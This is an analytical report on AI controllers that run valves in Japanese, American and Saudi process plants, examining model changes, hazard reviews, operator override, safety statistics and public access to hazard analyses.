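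The 35-day trial took place entirely in winter. During the longer test over the following year, the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C between seasons and the composition of the feed changed daily, according to Control Global. The companies did not say how much the feed varied. They reported stable operation, good product quality and about 40% less steam use than under manual control. A footnote to their release gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving does not apply to the plant's total energy use.

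Saving steam can also change the hazards. Suppose the reboiler needs 100 units of heat, and operators took 50 from steam and 50 from waste heat. With 40% less steam, the split becomes 30 from steam and 70 from waste heat. If the waste heat supply then halves, the column loses 35 units instead of 25, and the controller has to open the steam valve further to replace them. The real proportions are not public, but a HAZOP team would want to revisit the "less waste heat" deviation because the column now depends more on waste heat.

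The one figure ENEOS Materials gave for the AI's running time was an operating rate of at least 95% over the year, which it reported to a government meeting on 17 March 2023 (METI, *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回）議事録*, 2023). If that means 95% of a calendar year, the AI was off for up to 438 hours, or about 18 days. The company mentioned a temporary stop to replace the model but gave no other reasons for downtime. The reasons matter because a stop made because the level was swinging would be evidence against the controller, while a stop to service a computer would have little bearing on it.

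### Whether the model stayed the same

Yokogawa writes in its account of the project that a new version of the model, "with even higher stability", began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. According to the 2023 release, which seems to contradict this, workers modified the plant during a routine shutdown and "the same AI control model could remain in use" afterwards. Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa said more firmly in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that the same model "remained in use". Donepudi and colleagues write that the model resumed operation after the restart without needing retraining.

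In the government minutes, the plant's owner confirms that it replaced the model after the plant had restarted. The press releases do not confirm this, because the companies issued the first in March 2022, before the new version started, and the second does not mention a new version.

The accounts are consistent if the column restarted with the model from the trial and the companies replaced it in April. The old model would then have worked on the modified plant, and the companies would have replaced it to get better performance, not because it had failed. But the trial ended only 68 days before the end of April, and the plant was shut down for some of that time. The evidence that one model worked both before and after the modifications would therefore cover a few weeks, not the whole year.

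The companies may instead be calling a revised version "the same model" because its basic design had not changed. The minutes give no date for the stop, so the companies may also have replaced the model more than once.

If Yokogawa's April date is right, then on any of these readings most of the year's record comes from a version that had not been tested in the 35-day trial. That part of the record includes the first summer in which the AI controlled the valves directly. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, who helped develop the algorithm, said in the release that applying the model "as is" after maintenance implied that it was robust. A few weeks of operation would be only weak evidence of that.

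Donepudi and colleagues also compare FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning". This is probably loose wording. The other accounts describe separate versions that the companies revise and then install, which suggests that the controller does not rewrite its own rule in the plant. But none of the companies states outright that the rule stays fixed between versions. If it did not, there would be a change to review every day.

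### What the companies disclosed about each change

Yokogawa says it used information on how the AI had behaved in operation and data analyses from ENEOS Materials in the April 2022 revision, but it does not describe any checks on the revised model. The original model had an advisory period of three or six months, depending on the account, and the new version is very unlikely to have had one that long. Less than ten weeks passed between the trial and the end of April, and if the 95% refers to closed-loop operation, at most about 18 days of the following year were left for an advisory period.

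A shorter check may have been enough. If the engineers changed only a few settings, they could have run both versions on the simulator and examined every state in which the valve openings differed. They could also have fed live readings to the new version during the trial without connecting it to the valves. But a small revision can greatly change the controller's behaviour in states it rarely encounters, so a reviewer would need to see the comparison.

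The companies say even less about the modifications to the plant. Replacing a worn valve with an identical one would have little effect on the controller, but with a larger heat exchanger, the same valve opening would supply more heat, and a controller trained on the old equipment might overcorrect. The Guidelines advise companies to update the model whenever the equipment changes. The companies instead present it as a benefit that the model kept working without an update. Both positions can be reasonable if someone checked that the modifications did not affect the controller, but neither company describes such a check.

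The column's owner changed at about the same time. JSR, which had been responsible for evaluating the AI's safety, sold its elastomers business on 1 April 2022, and the business became ENEOS Materials. About a third of JSR's employees moved to the new company. Masataka Masutani was among them, which probably helped continuity. But the plant, the model and the responsible company all changed within about ten weeks, and separate reviews of these changes could miss how they affect one another.

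Formal adoption in 2023 was a natural point for another review, because it turned a test that the companies could have ended into a permanent way of running the column. The release gives four reasons for adoption: year-round stability, lower environmental impact, less work for operators and robustness. It includes no safety criteria for the decision and mentions no approval by an authority. Tanoguchi did not identify the version when he spoke about verifying the model with the Guidelines. He also said the industry needed "some third-party guidelines" to regulate what vendors can deliver, which suggests he did not think existing arrangements were sufficient.

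Plant staff told Yokogawa that the current model keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and that they wanted to narrow this to about 2%. A narrower range gives the controller less time to respond. If a disturbance raises the level by half a percentage point a minute, the level moves from its target to the 5% limit in ten minutes, but would reach a 2% limit in four. The controller may therefore have to move the valves sooner and faster, which passes more of the disturbance on to the heat supply. If the companies relaxed the limits on the AI's output to allow this, they would be weakening a safeguard as well as changing the model.

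Managers may also be tempted to move the target once the level is steadier. With a target of 50% and a band of five points, the level normally peaks at 55%. If the band narrowed to two points, the plant could raise the target to 53% and keep the same peak, but the average level would be closer to the high-level alarm. Staff expect tighter control to reduce the operators' workload further, so operators might also check the column less often. The interview does not describe a review of any of these effects, but the staff were discussing a goal, so a review may not yet have been due.

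The same applies to their proposal to use FKDPP in the downstream polymerisation plant, which turns butadiene into rubber. Staff said this would be difficult, though they did not say why. Polymerisation gives off heat, and a hotter mixture generally reacts faster and gives off still more. If cooling cannot keep up, the reaction can run away. A distillation column is not designed to contain such a reaction, so four good years there are little evidence of how a learned controller would handle one. The Guidelines would also require a new assessment.

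According to METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 5 回）議事録* (2024), ENEOS Materials had started a second AI project by 28 February 2024 and was still working out how to prepare the training data. The minutes do not name the process, so the project may or may not involve the polymerisation plant. They also do not mention a hazard review, but there was hardly any controller to review at that stage.

### Going back to the old model

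Plant staff were building a new model when Yokogawa interviewed them, and they were not worried that it might fail. If it did not work, one of them said, "we can go right back to our current model".

This protects against a new version that performs visibly worse. If the level starts to wander or steam use rises, staff can reinstall a version they know, and the column does not have to run on manual control for long. The option also makes it easier to admit that an upgrade has failed, because nobody has to defend the new version to keep the project going.

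Switching back to an earlier model does not undo harm that has already occurred. If a bad valve movement floods the column within 15 minutes, the operator has to stop the AI and set the valves by hand, and can leave replacing the model until the column is stable.

Reverting to the old model does not fix a fault that both versions share. Developers may have trained both on the same simulator, with the same reward and sensors. If the simulator misrepresents how the column behaves during a sudden loss of waste heat, both versions may fail in the same way. The old model may also no longer suit the plant, because a version that worked well in 2022 has not been tested on equipment installed in 2025. Staff would need to recheck it after each plant modification to keep it as a fallback.

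A new version may also be worse in ways that staff do not notice. Suppose it holds the level within 2% on ordinary days but responds badly to a disturbance that occurs once in five years. It would look better in daily use, so nobody would go back to the old version. The review before installation has to look for this kind of fault, and confidence in the fallback is a poor reason to shorten it.

### What four years without trouble can establish

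Suppose that Sakura's "without model-related problems" means no dangerous errors at all, and that such errors would occur independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$. The probability of seeing none in a period $T$ is then:

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run this quiet would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

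| Time without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 35 days | about 31 a year |
| 1 year | about 3 a year |
| 4 years | about 0.75 a year |
| 34 years | about 0.088 a year |
| 3,000 years | about 0.001 a year |

A four-year record without errors practically rules out a controller that makes a dangerous error every month, but not one that makes a dangerous error every 16 months. The fourth row corresponds to HSE's figure of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

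Counting adjustments instead of years gives the same bound. One adjustment every 15 minutes comes to about 140,000 in four years. If none was dangerous, the bound is about two dangerous adjustments in 100,000, or about 0.75 a year at 35,000 adjustments a year.

Replacing the model weakens even this bound, because the calculation assumes that the same controller ran throughout. If the companies installed a new version today, its record would start from zero, and after 35 days without an error its bound would be 31 errors a year, regardless of earlier versions' records. The combined record limits only the average rate across all versions. If one version ran for 47 months without errors and its successor then ran for a month at a rate of six errors a year, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing no errors in the whole four years.

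Engineers can reasonably treat the old version's record as some evidence about a new version if they know that the two behave alike. To know that, they would have to compare the two, and the companies have not described such a comparison. It is also unknown how many versions there have been since April 2022 and whether the model that staff were building was ever used.

The record also depends on when the AI was running. If operators switched it off whenever the column behaved strangely, the record would omit the hardest hours and any errors the AI would have made during them. An AI that was off for 5% of the time could have missed most of the conditions that matter. This is a reason to publish the cause of each stop along with the operating rate.

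Even with a fixed model and a complete record, four years is too short to measure how often rare accidents happen. The period includes only four winters, and a combination of cold, rain and unusual feed that occurs once in 20 years on average has an 82% chance of not occurring in that time. To show directly that accidents happen less than once in 1,000 years, the column would have to run for 3,000 years without one.

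ENEOS Materials could set a tighter upper bound on the accident rate by counting how often the interlocks had to act. If they did not have to act in four years, the bound on demands for them is 0.75 a year. With an independent interlock that fails once in 100 demands, the bound on accidents falls to 0.0075 a year, or one in about 130 years. The company can establish the interlock's reliability through regular tests, without waiting for an accident. It would need a separate count of demands for each version of the model, and neither ENEOS Materials nor Yokogawa has published such a count.

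## What other operators have disclosed, 2021 to 2026

The Yokkaichi controller moves two valves. In December 2021, a month before the Yokkaichi trial began, ENEOS Corporation announced that an AI had run 12 valves at once for two days at its refinery in Kawasaki, near Tokyo. The American refiner Big West and the Saudi oil company Aramco have also let learned controllers act on their processes without an operator approving each action. Other companies may have done the same with less publicity, so these three are only examples.

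The companies are often vague about whether the AI moves valves itself or sends targets to existing controllers, a distinction that matters to a hazard review.

### Setting a target or setting a valve

An AI can set the target of a PID loop, called the setpoint, and let the loop adjust the valve, or it can set the valve opening directly, as at Yokkaichi. The two arrangements behave differently when conditions change between AI actions.

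Suppose hot oil heats a column's reboiler through a single valve. The flow of a liquid through a valve is roughly

$$q = k\,u\sqrt{\Delta p}$$

where $q$ is the flow in cubic metres an hour, $u$ is the fraction by which the valve is open, $\Delta p$ is the pressure drop across it in bar, and $k$ depends on the valve's size. Let $k$ be 40. With the valve half open and a pressure drop of 1 bar, the flow is 20. Then another unit stops drawing oil, and the pressure drop rises to 1.44 bar. If the AI has set the opening, the flow rises to 24 and stays there until the AI acts again. If the AI has set a target of 20, the PID loop measures the excess and closes the valve to about 42%, with no new instruction from the AI.

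A limit also protects more when it applies to the setpoint rather than the valve. Capping the valve at 60% open allows a flow of 24 at the first pressure but nearly 29 at the second. Capping the setpoint at 24 keeps the maximum target flow the same at both pressures, and a HAZOP team can work out how much heat that flow brings into the column.

The third difference is what happens when someone stops the AI or its computer fails. A PID loop keeps holding the last target, but an operator has to take over by hand if the AI was setting the valve opening itself.

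None of this protects the plant from a bad target. If the AI sets a target of 30, the loop will deliver a flow of 30. The loop also adds a risk from faulty flow readings. If the target is 20 and the flow meter reads a quarter too low, the loop opens the valve until the true flow is almost 27, whereas a fixed valve opening would not change unless the AI relied on the same meter. And if the AI changes its targets faster than the loop can settle, the AI and the loop can together make the flow oscillate.

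Setpoint control is therefore usually safer, but it needs a working control loop. Staff at Yokkaichi had turned to AI because conventional control had failed on those two valves, so the AI had no satisfactory loop to send a target to.

### Kawasaki: from 12 valves to nine, and then a crude unit

The Kawasaki trial ran on a unit that extracts butadiene from a mixture of similar substances. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021), the AI predicts future sensor readings and the valve movements needed in response. It learned from past plant data supplemented with simulated data. During the two-day trial, it monitored 25 factors, such as temperature, pressure and flow.

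The announcement includes a graph of one product property. The AI had forecast that the reading would pass its upper limit if nobody acted, so it acted, and the reading stayed in range. Nobody can check that forecast, because the AI's action changed the outcome. But the companies could check the forecasts for periods when no valve moved. The announcement doesn't give the typical error for those periods, which a reviewer could use to judge how far to trust the other forecasts.

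ENEOS began using the AI continuously on the butadiene unit in January 2023 and announced this in August (ENEOS Corporation, 2023). By then the AI was monitoring 13 factors and adjusting nine valves. A second system started in January 2024 on a much larger unit, which splits crude oil into fractions at close to atmospheric pressure. ENEOS Corporation (2024) reports that this system controls 24 factors with 13 valves and monitors as many as 930 sensors. Both systems are in regular operation, according to ENEOS's undated company page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

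ENEOS Corporation (2021) had planned a larger system for the crude unit. In slides for a government council in March 2021, it expected the AI to monitor 70 to 80 variables and operate 30 to 40 valves. The butadiene system also went from operating 12 valves in the trial to nine in continuous use. A hazard review might have removed some valves from the AI's control, or the engineers might have found that those valves made little difference. The companies may also have counted differently from one document to the next. They do not explain the change in any of the announcements, although whether they withheld any valves from the AI for safety reasons would be one of the most useful things they could disclose.

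It is also unclear whether the AI at Kawasaki "adjusts" the 13 valves by setting their openings or by sending setpoints to PID loops that control them. A diagram of the planned system in the 2021 slides shows the AI's entries going to the operating panel, where the operator's entries had gone before, and an operator can normally enter either kind of value there. If the AI enters setpoints, the loops would keep controlling the valves after someone stopped the AI. If it enters openings, the operator might have to take over 13 valves during a switch from one crude oil to another, which is one of the disturbances the system is meant to handle.

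The number of valves also makes the hazard review harder. If each valve is at either its highest or lowest permitted opening, two valves have four combinations, but 13 valves have 8,192. A team could not discuss them all, so it would have to either select cases with a simulator or confirm that the independent protection works for any combination.

Sensor failures would also be routine on a unit this size. If each of the 930 sensors failed once in 20 years on average, one would fail about every eight days. The AI may not need most of them at any given moment, but a reviewer would want to know what it does when a reading it depends on freezes or drifts, and the announcements do not cover this.

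#### The planned stages and the published assessment

According to the 2021 slides, ENEOS Corporation planned to test a model that only stabilised the unit in a simulator, then in advisory operation on the real unit, then in automatic control. After developers had added the ability to optimise production and energy use, the new model would go through all three stages again. The companies at Yokkaichi have not described repeating their tests in this way when they replaced their model in 2022.

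The plan does not show what happened to smaller revisions. In the subsidy programme's casebook, ENEOS Corporation says that owning plants is an advantage because it can alternate quickly between developing a model and trying it out. Quick cycles help find faults, but they leave less time for advisory operation before each new version takes control. The company has not disclosed how long its advisory periods lasted or which versions went through one. It ran a limited proof of concept before full development, but the stated purpose was to judge the vendor's technology and the project's feasibility.

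The same slides say that the project used the Guidelines. The resulting assessment, summarised in a 2021 document on the FDMA's website, required a range limit and a signal for unfamiliar conditions. It probably concerns the butadiene unit, because it describes an AI that both stabilises and optimises a plant. According to the slides, the butadiene unit was to get such an AI, while the crude unit was to get a stabilising model first. The crude unit needed a separate assessment, but none has been found. The companies plan to sell the system as a package, and any other refinery where they install it will also need its own assessment.

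No HAZOP of either unit has been found. In a picture of refinery work in 2030, the slides show "AI risk assessment" beside automated maintenance planning as a future tool for staff, so the phrase most likely means using AI to assess risks rather than assessing the risks of AI.

#### Who would take over

ENEOS Corporation has not said in its announcements or slides who may stop the AI or what happens after that. Someone at the refinery can surely stop it, but it is harder to know how well that person could then run the unit, since the company's stated reason for the project is a growing shortage of skilled operators. In the casebook, the company hopes that a small crew could keep a plant running during an epidemic, and that staff freed from the controls could inspect equipment instead. Both are benefits, but they leave fewer people, with less recent practice, to take over when something goes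 wrong.

Kansai Electric Power raises this concern in the same casebook about automated inspection at its power stations. The company still relies on experienced staff to respond to accidents, and fears that skills will decline as routine work is automated. To limit the loss, its new manuals include the points that require judgement as well as the steps. A refinery could do the same for its valves, though operators would learn much less from notes than from running the unit by hand.

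### Big West: new targets every few minutes

The AI at Big West controls a debutaniser, a column that removes butane and lighter substances from petrol components. The refiner developed the application with Imubit, an American vendor of AI for refineries. An article in the trade magazine PTQ (*Q3 2025 Issue*, 2025) describes how the team estimated product quality from other measurements, built a model of the process, and used reinforcement learning to train a controller on that model for the equivalent of years. The controller then ran the column in closed loop. A diagram in the same issue presents the system as in use across the whole site.

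Imubit's controllers work through the plant's existing automation. The vendor's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* describes a controller that writes to the APC or the DCS minute by minute, within limits that the plant's engineers set. An article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) on the same kind of system describes new setpoints every few minutes. If Big West uses the standard arrangement, its PID loops still move the valves and would keep working if the AI stopped.

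An APC between the AI and the loops can add protection because it has its own limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature. But the two can conflict, for example if the AI raises the target for feed to the column while the APC is holding the feed down to stay below a pressure limit. The APC's limit should take priority, and the engineers need to have tested that it does. They also need to check that the AI will not respond to the shortfall by raising the target further.

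According to Imubit's *Unlock new value*, operators can restrict the neural network to the bounds they want at any hour. If the AI may set a column temperature anywhere from 90°C to 110°C, an operator who distrusts it during a storm could narrow the range to 98–102°C. This is easier than stopping the AI, and an operator would probably need less courage to do it in front of a manager. It also makes any record of the AI's performance harder to interpret, because an AI held within a very narrow range is almost switched off but may still count as running.

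A reviewer would need to know whether an operator can widen the range as well as narrow it. If the engineers' limits are locked, a tired operator can at worst restore the full approved range. Otherwise, the limits depend on the judgement of whoever is on shift.

The PTQ article says that senior operators validated the model's predictions and took part in training sessions, which is the closest it comes to describing a safety review. Experienced operators are well placed to spot nonsensical predictions, but the article presents their involvement partly as a way to win support. Checking predictions also differs from examining what would happen if the controller acted on a wrong one.

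That question matters more when a plant uses AI to increase throughput. The article credits the AI with a 2% increase. If the column had been running at 94% of the load at which it floods, that increase would take it to about 96% and remove a third of the margin. The column may have had far more room, but a review should establish how much before anyone treats the increase as a gain.

According to the diagram, Imubit's service also includes "continuous model updates". This probably means that engineers retrain the model regularly, not that the model updates itself in the plant. Even so, each update would probably count as a change under the American process safety rule, so a refinery that updates often has to decide which updates need a full review. It is not known whether Big West has a rule for this, or what hazard review preceded the first closed-loop run.

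### Fadhili: one section at a time

Yokogawa then used FKDPP on a much more dangerous process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's acid gas removal unit washes natural gas with an amine solution that absorbs carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which can kill within minutes at high concentrations. Steam then drives these gases out of the solution so the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa announced the deployment on 29 October 2025, and Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* describes several coordinated agents that control the unit "directly and autonomously".

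The word "directly" does not establish whether the agents at Fadhili move valves themselves. *FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence* (Hwang and Mukund, 2022) uses "direct control" for Imubit's neural networks, which work through existing controllers. In both cases the word may mean only that no person approves each action. If the agents at Fadhili set valve openings, a sudden change in steam pressure would alter the heat supply until an agent responded.

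The safety work followed the same broad order as at Yokkaichi. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa built a simulator, trained the agents on it, evaluated their "reliability and validity", and then connected them to its CENTUM VP control system to use the plant's existing safety functions. Those functions may not have been designed for the mistakes an AI might make.

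Aramco and Yokogawa introduced the AI in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until it controlled the core process. This limits how much can go wrong at first, but the early phases cannot fully test the last one. If an agent controls only the steam and uses too little, the amine returns to the absorber with some hydrogen sulphide still in it and cleans the gas less well. An operator who still controls the amine flow sees this and increases the flow, so the mistake does little harm. Once another agent controls the flow, that agent must make the correction. The companies would need to test the agents together on the simulator before the final phase, including cases in which one of them fails.

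The savings could also reduce the safety margin. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. Suppose "amine" means the amount circulating, and the plant used to circulate 100 units when the gas needed 80. If hydrogen sulphide in the feed rose enough to require 15% more amine, the need would be 92, which the old flow would have covered without adjustment. After a 12.5% cut, the flow would be only 87.5, and the AI would have to raise it in time. A good controller may well do so faster than a person, but the plant would now depend on the controller for protection that the surplus flow used to provide, so a HAZOP based on the old flow would need to be reviewed.

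The deployment was still being evaluated in detail when it was announced, so the savings are early results. The hazard review, the limits on the agents and the procedure for stopping them remain open questions.

### Two projects that do not yet qualify

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations at its Ruwais site with the automation company Honeywell, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). In Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*, Honeywell's Jim Masso describes AI agents "actively managing process abnormalities". This could mean that the agents change setpoints themselves or that they tell operators which setpoints to change. Without an account of what the software did during the trial, we cannot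 count Ruwais as a case of closed-loop operation by a learned controller.

The Swedish fuel company Preem agreed in 2025 to use Imubit's AI system on the catalytic cracker at its Lysekil refinery. The agreement alone is not evidence that the system has started controlling the cracker.

### How the disclosures compare

In the table, "documented" means the answer comes from a summary of an AI assessment published by a government body. Such a summary shows what the companies required of the AI, but not whether the finished system met the requirement. "Stated" means the answer comes from a company, a vendor or a trade article. "Not found" means searches or the companies' announcements and slides have produced no answer. "Open" means only that the answer is not established, and the operator or vendor may have given it elsewhere.

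| Question | Yokkaichi | Kawasaki | Big West | Fadhili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may the AI change? | Stated: two valves | Stated: nine valves on one unit, 13 on another | Stated: a debutaniser; variables open | Stated: acid gas removal; variables open |
| Valves or setpoints? | Stated: valves | Stated: "valves"; whether by opening or setpoint not found | Stated for Imubit's product: setpoints | Open |
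| AI assessment or hazard review? | Documented: AI assessment, for advisory operation; HAZOP not found | Documented: AI assessment, for closed-loop operation; HAZOP not found | Stated: operators validated predictions; hazard review open | Stated: vendor evaluated reliability; hazard review open |
| Limits on the output? | Documented; values not found | Documented; values not found | Stated for Imubit's product; values open | Open |
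| Interlocks? | Stated; details not found | Documented; details not found | Open | Stated: existing safety functions; details open |
| Who can stop the AI? | Stated: operators | Not found | Open; operators can narrow its limits, as stated for Imubit's product | Open |
| What then takes over? | Stated: manual operation through the DCS | Not found | Open | Open |
| What can be read? | Assessment summary, government minutes, press releases, interviews | Assessment summary, progress slides, press releases | Trade articles, vendor's pages | Trade reports of the announcement |

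ENEOS Corporation's published assessment for Kawasaki is better than the Yokkaichi assessment in one important respect, because it covers an AI whose output goes straight into the plant, which is how the company later used it. The Yokkaichi assessment covers an AI that only gave advice. However, the Yokkaichi disclosures say more about the period between the assessment and routine use, including the questions engineers asked, the faults they found during advisory operation and the operators' calls about stopping the AI. Less has been established about Big West and Fadhili than about either of these plants.

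Both assessments became public through the same Japanese subsidy programme. This section has no comparable source for the two cases outside Japan, and what is known about them comes from vendors and the trade press.

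## How much of the safety analysis is public at the end of 2026

By October 2026, the AI at Yokkaichi had controlled its two valves for more than four years. Outsiders can read about how the companies trained it and how much steam it saves, but they can read very little of the analysis behind the decision to let it control the valves.

The American process safety rule does not apply in Japan, but it is a good guide to what a complete review file contains. Besides the safe limits, diagrams and interlocks mentioned earlier, its eCFR text requires employers to record the consequences of operating outside those limits and the design basis of the relief system. Operating procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is required and make qualified operators responsible for it. Training records must show who was trained, when, and how the employer checked that they understood. A file for an AI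 trial also needs the AI's limits, its tests and the model version.

| Part of the file | What it would contain | Yokkaichi |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and drawings | Valves and sensors the AI uses; piping and instrument diagrams | Outline published; diagrams not found |
| HAZOP worksheets | Deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and actions, with the AI among the causes | Not found |
| Independence of protection | The sensor, logic and valve behind each trip, and any that the AI shares | Interlocks and alarms stated without detail; independence not found |
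| AI operating limits | Permitted valve openings, speed of movement, where the limits run | Range limit published for advisory operation; rule-based limits stated for the trial; values not found |
| Test scenarios and results | Conditions tried, pass marks, results for each version of the model | Types of data published; checks stated without detail; scenarios and pass marks not found |
| Override procedure and training | When to stop the AI, who may do so, what the valves do next, records of practice | Power to stop the AI stated without detail; procedure and training not found |
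| Change approval | Reason, safety impact, duration and authorisation, for direct control and for each new model | Not found |
| Sign-off | Who accepted the remaining risk, when, and with which actions still open | JSR's responsibility for the safety evaluation stated; sign-off not found |
| AI assessment form | Risk avoidance level and the reasons for it | Summary published; completed form not found |

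"Published" means the item appears in the 2021 summary from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. "Stated without detail" means a company or its staff mentioned it in a release, an interview or a government meeting. "Not found" means it appears in none of these sources. Searches in Japanese and English covered the completed assessment form, but there was no separate search for the HAZOP worksheets, protection studies, override procedure or approval records. Those documents may therefore be public, and even if they are not, they may well exist in the plant's files.

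Some of these gaps would be much easier to fill than others. HAZOP worksheets are hard to follow without the plant's drawings, but the companies could disclose in one sentence whether the high-level trip uses a sensor that the AI does not read, without revealing anything about how FKDPP works. In the earlier invented example, that difference alone changed the average time between accidents from 17 years to 100.

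### Who may read a hazard analysis

The American process safety rule requires employers to analyse their hazards but not to publish the results. Employers must give employees and their representatives access to the process hazard analysis and to all other information the rule makes them prepare, but neighbours, researchers and other companies have no right of access. Employers cannot withhold trade secrets from the people who carry out the analysis, though they may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Employees can also see trade secrets in the finished analysis, subject to procedures in a separate rule.

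Employees' access to the safety analysis could matter a great deal in an AI trial. An operator worried by an unfamiliar valve movement could check whether the HAZOP team had considered it. A union could ask its own engineer to read the worksheets before the trial, although confidentiality terms might limit what the engineer could say in public.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which also requires hazard analyses at many plants. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, reproduces a version of the programme's employee provision that gives employees the same right of access as the process safety rule. Unlike that rule, the programme also gives the public some information, but the agency keeps changing how much.

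EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in February, describes how public access to information about plants' chemical hazards has changed. In 2017, the agency gave any member of the public the right to request specified information about a plant's chemical hazards and receive it within 45 days. It withdrew that right in 2019 because of security concerns. In 2024, it restored the right for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. The agency chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case toxic releases it examined would stay within that distance.

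The 2026 proposal would end the companies' duty to answer such requests. A government website, the Public Data Tool, would instead provide five kinds of information about each plant:

- the names of its regulated substances
- their safety data sheets
- its accident history
- its emergency response arrangements
- its scheduled exercises

EPA would remove the website's map and let people search only by county or facility name. It estimates that the 2024 access requirements cost companies $12.8 million a year.

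None of the five items is a hazard analysis. The 2024 rule came closer, because it required plants to share safety recommendations they had declined about gaps between the standards they were built to and current ones. For example, a neighbour could have found out that a company had refused to add a separate level sensor that a team had recommended to meet a newer standard. EPA now proposes to drop this requirement too.

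*RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026), an article from the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that states and industry groups had challenged the 2024 rule in court. It lists the access duties among the provisions with set compliance dates. Comments on the 2026 proposal closed on 11 May, and it is unclear whether EPA has since issued a final rule.

The proposed website also has practical problems. According to EDGI (2026), which monitors access to federal environmental information, the Public Data Tool disappeared in April 2025, making it harder for people to judge the proposed changes to it. EPA suggests that residents who want more information ask their local emergency planning committee. But in a 2023 survey that the agency cites, 1,236 of about 3,790 committees, or roughly one in three, were inactive or of unknown status.

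It is still unclear what the EU's Seveso III Directive on major-accident hazards and Japanese law require companies to publish. The Yokkaichi summary is not evidence of what Japanese law requires, because it came out of a subsidy programme and non-binding guidelines. A Japanese company might have wider duties to disclose than an American one, or none.

### What newer guidance asks developers to record

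Engineers now have more advice on what to write down than they did when the Guidelines came out in 2021. *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, has clauses on documentation, acceptance criteria, virtual and physical testing, and feedback from incidents. Another clause covers a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, which is close to the purpose of the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi.

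The report covers three situations: AI that carries out a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. The Yokkaichi trial fits the third, so a company running a similar trial could use the report even though its AI is not a safety system.

ISO/IEC explain in the introduction that a model is easier to reconcile with functional safety when it rests on a known scientific relationship between its inputs and outputs. A learned controller for a distillation column is an awkward case because engineers understand the physics of distillation well enough to build a simulator, but that does not mean they understand the rule the controller learned on it equally well.

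*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a British guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives more practical detail. It describes how to build an assurance case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The guide organises the case under ten headings, including hazard analysis, data, human factors and maintenance.

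For the hazard analysis, the Institution keeps the familiar guide words, such as "too much" and "too late", and adds failures specific to AI, including distribution shift, where plant conditions drift away from those in the training data. The Institution suggests that a data scientist join the team, since engineers may not know how an AI model fails. It also recommends a rule-based protective layer in many cases, and warns that an AI may increase how often the conventional safety system has to act.

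The guide also divides the inputs a model may receive into four sets, which a company could use to organise its test scenarios. For the Yokkaichi column, invented examples might be:

| Set of inputs | Invented test |
|---|---|
| Anything the software can accept | A feed temperature of 900°C, which is physically absurd but a valid number |
| Normal use, including the weather | Cold feed during a rainstorm |
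| Failures elsewhere in the plant | A level sensor frozen at 50% |
| Deliberate attack | An intruder who lowers every level reading by three points |

A year of past operating records would mostly test the controller in normal use. The records might include one or two sensor failures, but probably no attack. If a company published how many scenarios it had tried in each set and how many the controller had failed, readers could see which sets had little testing without learning any valve limits.

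The Institution of Engineering and Technology doubts that testing alone can show that an AI meets the failure rates in current safety standards. Its view is consistent with the earlier calculation based on HSE's failure rate. Publishing test results would help, but readers would therefore also need the reasoning about how the plant is protected.

The Institution advises developers to rerun tests against the original pass criteria when they alter a model. If they retrain a model after the incoming data have drifted, they should test it again and update the assurance case before it returns to operation. The guide came out two years after the Yokkaichi trial, but the companies could apply it to any new version of their model.

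In 2024 there was no agreed body of knowledge on how to assure the safety of AI, and the Institution cautions that following its guide may not be enough to comply with the law. ISO and IEC approved work in 2023 on TS 22440, which is meant to turn their report into preliminary requirements. They planned to publish it in 2026, but it is unclear whether they have. It is also unclear what developers are asked to record under the cyber-security agencies' 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment.

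The Institution's chapters on hazards, specification and data cover what developers should analyse and keep up to date, but not what they should show the public, so a company could follow them closely without publishing anything.

### The case for secrecy

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason to withhold part of a review file. Yokogawa sells FKDPP, and a rival could learn from the reward formula, the training scenarios and the algorithm's settings. The plant owner also has secrets, because a column's temperatures and flows can reveal its yield to another rubber maker. But the American rule defines a trade secret as confidential information that gives a company an opportunity for an advantage over competitors. A rival seems unlikely to gain any advantage from learning that the operators practised stopping the AI, or that the trip has its own sensor.

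Security is a stronger reason, at least for the worksheets. EPA based its 2019 withdrawal partly on a Department of Justice study from 2000, which found that collecting scattered public information in one place could help criminals choose a target. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, similarly warned in its comment on the 2026 proposal that too much transparency could help terrorists and hostile states.

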